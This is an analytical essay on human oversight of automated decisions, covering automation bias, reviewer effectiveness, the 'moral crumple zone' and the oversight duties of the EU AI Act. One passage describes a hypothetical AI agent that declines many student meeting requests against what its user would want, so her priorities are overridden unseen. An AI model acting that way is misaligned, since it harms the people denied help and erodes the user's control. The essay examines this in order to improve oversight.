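*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, and where it was not, the combination did better than either. Those experiments predate current models, which are better than people at more tasks, so the losses may now be more common. The averages cannot show whether people overrode good advice or followed bad advice.

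### Authority, pressure and inattention

The evidence for inattention is the most direct, because researchers have changed people's workload and seen errors appear and disappear as a result. The best experimental evidence for authority is that the doctors trusted wrong diagnoses, and that belief in the aid's superior judgment contributes to errors of commission. Selective adherence and algorithm aversion count against any general claim that people defer to computers. The crews around the Vincennes and the cyclist in the tunnel are vivid examples of deference, but they are single cases that Weggemans chose because they illustrate it.

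Pressure is the least studied of the three in the laboratory, where volunteers cannot lose their jobs for rejecting too many flags, as naviHealth's case managers reportedly could for missing a target. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often real reviewers comply against their own judgment. Pressure can also improve decisions. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who checks whether decisions were right is likely to get more careful reviewers than one who counts how often they depart from the system.

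It is harder to say why a particular reviewer confirmed a particular output. Experimenters know the right answer because they set the task, but in hiring, people may disagree about what a fair choice would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed correct outcome it is difficult to show that automation bias distorted one, and concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove it.

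## What a reviewer needs, and whether reviewers can be the safeguard

An office can find out whether a caseworker had what she needed to reject a particular flag, even though it may never learn why she confirmed it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer does this effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

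### Four things a caseworker can lack

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker lacks it if her screen has no "reject" button, or if the payments department always stops the money before her rejection arrives. Sterz and colleagues call a control that has no effect a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as stopping an entire production line for no reason. If her manager removed the button, the design compels her without any threat, as it does the driver at the locked gate. If a careless update removed it, she is just as powerless, though nobody has compelled her.

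Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and act on it. To deal with the flooded man's claim, the reviewer has to know that the system ignores letters, that his file contains one, and that the office does not count insurance money as income. If the office keeps such letters where she cannot open them, she is uninformed. But even if the office gives her every document, she may lack this knowledge because she trusts the score and leaves the file closed. Of all the ways she can fail, this one most resembles unexamined authority. Giving her more documents would not help, since she does not think she needs them.

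Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex as a robot is about to injure someone has self-control in this sense, while someone severely short of sleep may not. Sterz and colleagues also imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person could not help losing focus. The caseworker may be in much the same state by the thirtieth flag on a Friday afternoon, looking at each file without taking anything in. Her inattention involves neither coercion nor deference, and anyone else at her desk would probably drift off too.

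A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software may have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, yet use them to mark down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly. Nobody is forcing him, and he is not deferring to anything. Sometimes the job itself gives a reviewer conflicting aims. A recruiter may have to correct unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates, but she cannot do both if she can correct a ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

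Coercion has no obvious place among the four conditions. Under the manager's limit of one rejection in twenty, the caseworker has a working button, has read the letter, is alert and wants to help the man, but she confirms the flag to keep her contract. Sterz and colleagues discuss a milder pressure, the duty to file a report after each override, and suggest that it can give reviewers unfitting intentions. This places the fault in the reviewer. An employer who accepted that might retrain her or hire someone more conscientious, but the next caseworker would face the same limit. An office that uses the four conditions should therefore also ask what happens to reviewers who override the system.

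The conditions also help to settle who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she handles a risk. An effective reviewer, on this view, is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. If they are right, an office cannot fairly blame a caseworker for a wrongful suspension that she could not have prevented or could not have recognised. It may be able to blame whoever kept the means or the information from her.

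### Present in every decision

The caseworker could meet all four conditions on each claim and still not be overseeing the system. Baum and Laux call the role of a person in the loop constitutive, because no decision is made without her, and the role of a person on the loop corrective. They argue that oversight belongs to the corrective role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks the AI creates.

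If every suspension requires a caseworker's click, she is part of the process that produces suspensions, and her forty clicks show only that the process has run forty times. She is doing the office's ordinary work when she decides the flooded man's claim. But she can also oversee the system, for example by noticing that it has wrongly flagged several insurance payments this month and getting someone to repair it.

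Baum and Laux warn that the two roles conflict, because someone who has to keep a process moving lacks the distance to criticise it. Long use of a system can also wear down independent judgment. They describe an intensive care doctor overseeing an early-warning system who has gradually absorbed its picture of which patients are in danger, and keeps that picture even when she overrides an alert. A caseworker who has handled fraud flags for years may similarly come to find every large deposit suspicious before she looks at the score. Where nobody else can oversee the system, Baum and Laux recommend software that shows where the overseer's decisions differ from an independent benchmark, and a further overseer at another level of the organisation.

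*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and leads to changes in the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

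In their hospital example, Gaube and colleagues place the radiologist who reads brain scans with an AI tool's help in the task layer. A senior colleague who audits the diagnoses and safety officers who watch for a decline in the tool's performance provide oversight. But elsewhere Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient as doing real-time oversight, so the same kind of work can count as either task work or oversight. The layers are most useful for showing what no individual reviewer can do. The caseworker meets wrong flags one at a time, among many right ones, while a supervisor with a month of decisions could see that insurance payments account for a large share of the mistakes.

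The framework also distinguishes three aims, in order of difficulty. A reviewer may take over when the system fails, find its errors, or combine her judgment with its output so that together they do better than either alone. The caseworker who decided the ten claims with extra documents and deferred on the other ninety achieved the third aim, with 93.5 of 100 claims right. An office that expects this from her has to tell her which ten claims to decide herself.

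### Setting limits before an agent acts

AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions for their users, leave even less room for a person to approve each step. The main example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every action, but she would find some harms too late if she only read summaries afterwards.

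Over a week, the agent declines many meeting requests for its user, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. Most of the refusals go to her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her main duties and would reject this pattern, but she cannot see it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent do much of the oversight beforehand, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, she might add that student meetings take priority, or that the agent should ask before refusing a second student in one day.

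Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda, so they make revision part of the process. But later revision does not help the students whom the agent turned away in the first week, who still miss their meetings. For irreversible decisions, the process would need strict rules about when to stop and ask, and those rules work only if somebody has foreseen the kind of trouble that should trigger them.

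The proposal builds on an account of meaningful human control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

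The fraud score fails the tracking condition in the flooded man's case because it would be the same with or without the letter in his file. A caseworker can make up for this by reading the letter, so that the office's decision depends on where the money came from. If she just approves the flag, the decision does not depend on that. Tracing can fail even though every suspension has a named person attached to it. An engineer may know that the system ignores letters but not that the office relies on it to stop payments, while the caseworker knows how the office uses the flags but may not know that the letters are ignored.

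The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, and which ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish near reasons, such as the need to brake now, from distant ones, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow the driver's plan. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that tracking what the people in charge happen to want is not enough, and that the system must respond to reasons that actually count for or against an action. For example, if an office's managers mainly want to save money, a system that suspended as many payments as possible would track their wishes very well.

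Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Answering here means giving an account, which is less than accepting blame. But the argument depends on how much real opportunity she had, and a user who can only accept a supplier's default settings has very little.

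### Green's objection

All these proposals assume that people can oversee automated systems if the work is arranged properly. Ben Green (2021), who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, criticizes policies that rely on this assumption. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, and others require that officials keep their discretion.

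Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Reviewers follow wrong outputs, override right ones, and let the output change how they weigh a case. He also told the *Financial Times* that reviewers have tight schedules and many cases, as reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm because people believe in it. Suppose a city wants to buy a fraud detector that often makes mistakes. Critics say it is too unreliable to decide whether people can pay their rent, and the city replies that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the caseworker cannot catch the errors, this reply answers the criticism without making any claimant safer. It also gives the supplier and the city someone else to hold responsible, usually a junior member of staff.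 Green calls for more than a better definition of the reviewer's role. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion piece in which he warns against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms. Staff at the Pennsylvania hotline were less likely to follow faulty scores than correct ones, and Sterz and colleagues cite the hotline study among others in which people caught a system's errors. But Green's argument doesn't require that oversight always fails. If it works in some offices and fails in others, a policy that merely requires a reviewer does not distinguish between them.

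His second criticism also assumes that governments would face harder questions if they could not point to a reviewer, but they may go ahead without one. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon et al., 2026) describes how the Australian government gradually removed human review from its Robodebt scheme. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Removing the reviewers did not in itself bring the scheme under scrutiny, though keeping them might not have either, because the rule they would have applied was itself at fault.

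### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how a reviewer can be blamed for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for it, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation.

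Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the affected tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline, although the managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks before the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

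The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. She argues that the press and the public judged them as though they had controlled the plant, when they were working from misleading instruments. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access. A caseworker whose name is on a suspension is in a similar position if she confirmed the flag without being able to open the claim's documents.

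Elish says this can happen by accident. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, describe a deliberate version, which they call agency laundering. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. He appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to abolish it, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. By hiding his part in the decision, he prevents his colleagues from asking him for his reasons.

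An office does the same if it cites its caseworkers' approval as an independent check while knowing that they approve nearly everything. A high approval rate does not prove laundering, however. Rubel and colleagues also imagine a department head who expects the same vote but appoints the committee because he believes in democratic government, which is not laundering. Similarly, caseworkers whose office gives them the time and power to reject flags may still confirm most of them.

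The phrase "human in the loop" makes it easier to pretend that a person controls an automated decision. Wilson and colleagues call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the loop to robots, where information runs from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the machine, so a person within that circuit really does control something. Someone "kept in the loop" by a friend only receives news and isn't expected to act on it. Decisions about people do not run in a circuit, so the phrase suggests control whether or not the person has any. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence there is of it.

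### Oversight by institutions

Green's alternative makes institutions responsible for showing that their oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight is effective. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

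For the benefits office, this would mean that managers run a trial before the system goes live to show that caseworkers, given the planned number of flags and minutes per flag, catch mistakes like the flooded man's. If the trial did not show this, managers would have to change the work, find another safeguard or give up the system. The caseworker would no longer have to make up for a bad purchase. Institutional oversight can also catch errors that no reviewer could. Washington's records staff could not have found the wrong release dates by applying the department's formula more carefully, but someone who compared the formula with the court's ruling could have.

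But institutions can also approve systems without being able to assess them. Engin and colleagues give the example of the Basel II rules, which required international banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators received the disclosures but lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. A committee that approves a fraud detector based on its supplier's figures is like the caseworker who confirms a file without reading it. Approval also goes out of date. Engin and colleagues warn that a system may change as its operators retrain it or use it in new places, so a parliament that checks on it once a session is examining a historical record.

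An institution also cannot read every letter. It can discover that the system makes mistakes about insurance payments and order a fix, but only someone with the file can see that the system has made such a mistake in a particular case. Green's proposal allows for this kind of reviewer if the agency can prove that she is useful.

### Changing the reviewer's job

Other researchers respond to Green by trying to improve the reviewer's job. Sterz and colleagues warn against abandoning human oversight because of its flaws, and suggest several changes. Reviewers can train on cases where the system is wrong. They can also form their own view of a case before seeing the output, which seems to reduce its influence, although people are less willing to accept a system that makes them do this. Or the system can offer a set of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set contains only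 one answer, the decision is automatic, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people restricted to such a set have chosen more accurately. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that research on some of the other remedies has given inconsistent results.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues study what oversight is like for the people who do it. They held workshops in which four groups of three experts from computer science and psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

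The participants preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some also favoured tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may help reviewers' morale but does little for students whose answers are hard to grade. Participants also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues used these wishes and existing research on job satisfaction to make twelve recommendations for designing reviewers' screens.

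The workshops were small and gathered people's experiences and wishes, so they cannot show that the recommended screens would help anyone find more errors. They do show why "check everything" is a poor instruction. A caseworker with 15 seconds for each flag cannot follow it, and even a conscientious one will soon stop trying.

This research and Green's proposal are more compatible than they sound. Designers can develop forms of oversight that might work, and Green would make an agency prove that one of them does before relying on it. The two still disagree about laws that require oversight. Sterz and colleagues urge caution about such laws until it is clear what makes oversight effective, but they do not want to dismiss it as a safeguard. Green thinks the requirement itself lets bad systems through. When people could lose their homes, Green seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency,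 because the agency chooses the system and claimants suffer from its mistakes.

### Decisions reserved for people

So far the argument for a human reviewer has been that she prevents errors, but some philosophers think certain decisions belong to people even if a system would make them just as well. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka considers a judge who sentences someone to life in prison and a doctor who chooses a patient's treatment. She argues that the defendant and the patient are entitled to what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. To show it, somebody has to understand what the decision means for this person's life and take responsibility for it. A judge who reads out a system's sentence has not done so, even if the sentence is correct.

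Susienka adds that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty on the person in front of her may start to question the law that requires it, and she has less occasion to do so if she only passes on a sentence decided by a machine. The caseworker with a written rule and a "reject" button had the same advantage over one with no button, because she could find out that a rule was bad.

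One of Susienka's arguments is weaker. She says that people deserve a judgment about their own case rather than a report on people like them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But human experts also reason from other cases, as when a doctor recommends a drug because it helped most patients in a trial. The flooded man's complaint is better founded, because the system did not use an available fact about him.

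Engin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about governments without relying on respect. They define a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making these decisions, not only review them afterwards, because legitimate authority requires somebody who can bear responsibility and whom others can punish, overrule or remove. They make no claim about the quality of computers' decisions, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should not make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom.

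Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that well-designed systems can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. An applicant can find out whether changing one fact would have changed a system's answer, and nobody can run that test on a tired official. Engin and colleagues accept this, but reply that these advantages improve the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

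This reply does not quite answer the objection. A minister or the head of the benefits office could answer for the system as a whole, and could lose office if it treated people badly. Engin and colleagues respond to a related point by arguing that decisions in cases the rule-writers did not foresee cannot be attributed to them. That is convincing for a judge weighing an unusual crime, but less so for most suspended payments, where the office could have foreseen insurance money and written a rule for it.

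Error rates also support the objection. In the 90/80 example, an office that reserves every decision for the caseworker gets ten more claims in every hundred wrong. Some of those ten claimants lose money they were entitled to, and it is not obvious that they should prefer a mistake by someone who took their case seriously to a correct automated decision. A right to a human decision is easier to defend if claimants can choose whether to use it.

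A decision reserved for a person must also be one that the person really makes. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough, because people under pressure to conform will seldom use it. Engin and colleagues describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which the better a system gets, the harder it is to second-guess and the stronger the pressure to defer. Green's criticism therefore applies to reserved decisions as well. If the caseworker signs whatever the system recommends, the flooded man loses any accuracy her judgment might have added, and nobody gives his case their attention.

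Engin and colleagues argue that no improvement in a system could make it acceptable to delegate a decision in the core. Susienka is less strict. She wants the public to decide which decisions to reserve for humans, and accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best compromise. She would let a person who has suffered years of biased treatment by officials choose an AI judge.

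## Oversight duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation may let software prepare or even make decisions about benefits, loans or jobs, as long as somebody is able to oversee the software while it runs. Data protection law separately restricts decisions in which no person takes part. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its oversight duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

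The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If the benefits office bought its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Article 14 covers what the company has to build into the system, and Article 26 covers how the office has to use it. The caseworker has no duties under either article.

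### Which systems are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, as some medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services. Annex III includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring for loans, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

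The caseworker's system would almost certainly qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a draft set of examples, includes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler, who assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. An office therefore can't avoid the duties by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

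Some of the systems that have done the most harm would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. Washington's prison software and Australia's Robodebt scheme applied formulas that people had written, so they would probably not count as AI. The Commission's draft also leaves out software that health insurers use to check whether a claim is valid under a policy. On that reading, a private European insurer using a tool like nH Predict might not be subject to the duties, unless it was acting for a public health scheme or the tool counted as a medical device.

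The Act also exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. One of the European Commission's examples is software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But that assumes the careful review that oversight duties are meant to make possible. A case handler with forty files to finish may read only the summaries, and someone could then lose their treatment because the software left out a sentence.

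### Article 14 and the design of the system

The Omnibus did not change Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems, including suitable screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Providers must also consider risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If a provider intends its scoring system to support caseworkers who read the file, staff who confirm flags from the summary screen without reading the file are arguably misusing it. The provider could hardly call this unforeseeable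 after decades of research on automation bias, but it could reply that the staff are using the system for its intended purpose and doing the job badly.

The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, it could build in a "reject" button, or specify that the deployer's staff must open the file before they confirm a flag. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could in principle require staff to spend five minutes on every flag. It has a commercial reason not to, because the deployer would then need more staff to use its product.

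Article 14 then lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults. For the caseworker, this should mean learning that the score ignores letters and being able to notice when wrong flags about insurance payments start to accumulate.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. This is a low standard, since awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. Even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice. A provider might argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual are enough.

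Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A fraud score of 90 could mean that 90 out of 100 such claims are fraudulent, or only that this claim scored higher than 90% of the others. Suppose one claim in fifty is fraudulent. Even if every fraudulent claim were in the top tenth of scores, four out of five claims in that tenth would be honest. A caseworker who mistakes a ranking for a probability would trust the system far too much.

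The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This puts the freedom to refuse into law. A provider whose screen offers no way to reject a flag would almost certainly break the rule. The ability to reverse an output also matters when a person is only on the loop and sees a case after the system's decision, such as a suspension, has taken effect.

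Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or stop it in a way that brings it to a "safe state". For a robot arm, this usually means standing still. For a benefits system, the provider has to work out whether payments continue or are frozen after someone stops the system. Claimants who live from one payment to the next would be safer if the payments continued.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these five abilities, nor does it require a person to approve each decision. Under Article 14 alone, the office could let suspensions take effect automatically and have the caseworker watch for mistakes, provided she could step in effectively.

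### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to check an output, rather than requiring only that they be able to check it.

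How many false matches get through depends largely on whether the two people really work separately. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 false matches in 100. If the second person always follows the first, 20 in 100 will get through. The true figure is probably between 4 and 20 even when they work in different rooms, because they look at the same pair of similar faces and both know that the system has matched them.

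The two-person rule applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is available in the fields where mistakes harm people most, because a false match can lead to arrest or removal from the country. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. But a single officer's check might satisfy this rule, and the Act does not specify how thorough that check has to be.

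### Article 26 and the office

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the benefits office, competence would include knowing that an insurance payment for a flooded flat does not count as income. Training would cover the scoring system and its weaknesses.

"Authority" in Article 26 means formal power, which the office can grant by changing the caseworker's job description and account permissions. She can have it even if her colleagues ignore everything she says. A senior colleague whose word everyone follows has authority in Kojève's sense, but he lacks the authority Article 26 requires unless the office has given him the right to reject a flag.

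Providers and deployers of any AI system once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Under the Omnibus amendment, they only have to help staff develop it and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers left Article 26 unchanged, so an office with a high-risk system still has to find competent reviewers.

Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the system. If the office has reason to believe the system presents a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so the man with the flooded flat should learn that software played a part.

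Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and to send the results to the national supervisory authority. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight, which is much easier than producing the proof that Green wanted from agencies. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

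### What the caseworker gains

Once these duties apply, the office can no longer give the caseworker a screen that only lets her confirm flags. If the company sold the system that way, it would breach Article 14. If the office disabled the "reject" button, it would probably be ignoring the instructions for use and denying her the authority that Article 26 requires.

The manager's limit of one rejection in twenty is a harder case. The company has done its part, because the button works. The claimants could argue that a reviewer who risks her contract by rejecting a flag doesn't have the "necessary" authority, and that an employer who punishes her isn't supporting her. The office could answer that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its resources and activities. But the article protects this freedom so that the office can implement the provider's oversight measures, and a limit on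 rejections undermines them. The claimants' argument seems stronger, though the duties do not yet apply and no court has decided the question.

The articles also set no minimum time per case. A caseworker with two minutes for each flag may formally have all five abilities but have time to use almost none of them. Her lawyer could argue that time is part of the "necessary support", which the Act does not define. The twenty-minute rejection form raises a similar question for the company, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a long form makes that harder, though not impossible.

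Neither article ensures that the caseworker judges the claim, although the Act protects her ability to refuse. The office could train her, give her the right to reject flags and leave her enough time, and she might still confirm forty flags in ten minutes because she trusts the score. Article 26 requires the office to monitor the system but does not expressly require it to monitor how she reviews flags.

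The Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers' rights better than it does when employers use AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do the same. A government could forbid employers to discipline reviewers for well-founded overrides, and a union could negotiate a minimum time for reviewing each file.

### When the duties apply

The duties for systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk systems that are products or safety components will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

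Many existing systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. If a system is already in use before its compliance date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An unmodified scoring system that the benefits office has used since 2025 could therefore run for two years and eight months after December 2027 without meeting Articles 14 and 26. A bank's old credit-scoring system has no deadline unless its design changes significantly.

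This grace period covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. A company that lawfully sold one copy of a recruitment tool before December 2027 may keep selling the same version to new customers. This gives the company a reason to leave the design alone, since a major redesign would make all the duties apply, even if it was meant to make the tool easier to oversee.

The Commission may also limit parts of Article 14 for high-risk products covered by safety laws that offer equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

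### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product safety rules, will be responsible for most high-risk systems. For systems like the caseworker's, the provider assesses its own compliance before it starts selling the system. The flooded man could complain to the national authority if he thought the office or the company had broken the rules.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for many systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or group made both the system and the model. The AI Office has the same role for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. This generally covers providers, and other organisations that use the systems remain under national supervision. Suppose an AI company built the benefits office's scoring system on its own language model. The AI Office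 would examine whether the caseworker's screen meets Article 14, and a national authority would examine whether her workload and formal power meet Article 26. If her problem is a slow form combined with a tight schedule, neither authority would be responsible for the whole problem. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must reply within four months.

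The maximum fine for breaking either article is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this rule to somewhat larger companies. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. A benefits office that appoints powerless reviewers might therefore face no fine, even though a bank could face a large one for doing the same.

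### Guidelines and standards

The Commission could settle some of the open questions about targets and time in guidelines, but those published in May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. In the same document, the Commission said it would later issue guidelines on the requirements themselves, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects it must cover. The May guidelines had been due in February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as drafts after the Omnibus had changed the dates. Commission guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile published its own handbook on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

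Technical standards may affect providers more. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. It could determine what a review screen has to offer, but even a good standard for screens would do little to stop a manager from limiting how many rejections a reviewer can make.

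### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, already imposes an oversight duty. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, loan screening and decisions about eligibility for public services. Businesses that provide such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it, and must also plan for risks and explain results as far as is technically feasible.

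The statute is much less detailed than the EU AI Act. It has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14 and no provision like Article 26 on the competence, authority and support that reviewers need. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so an employer's duties to applicants it screens with a purchased tool are less clear than under the EU Act.

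The penalties are also much smaller. The science ministry can investigate a business, order it to correct a violation, and fine it up to 30 million won if it ignores the order. That is less than one per cent of the EU's €15 million. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

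## How courts and data protection law treat token human involvement

Lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal information since 2018, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Organisations often argue that this restriction does not apply because a member of staff approved the decision, so regulators and judges have had to work out when such approval counts as human involvement.

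### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Suspending a benefit would also qualify, since it stops a payment the claimant may be legally entitled to.

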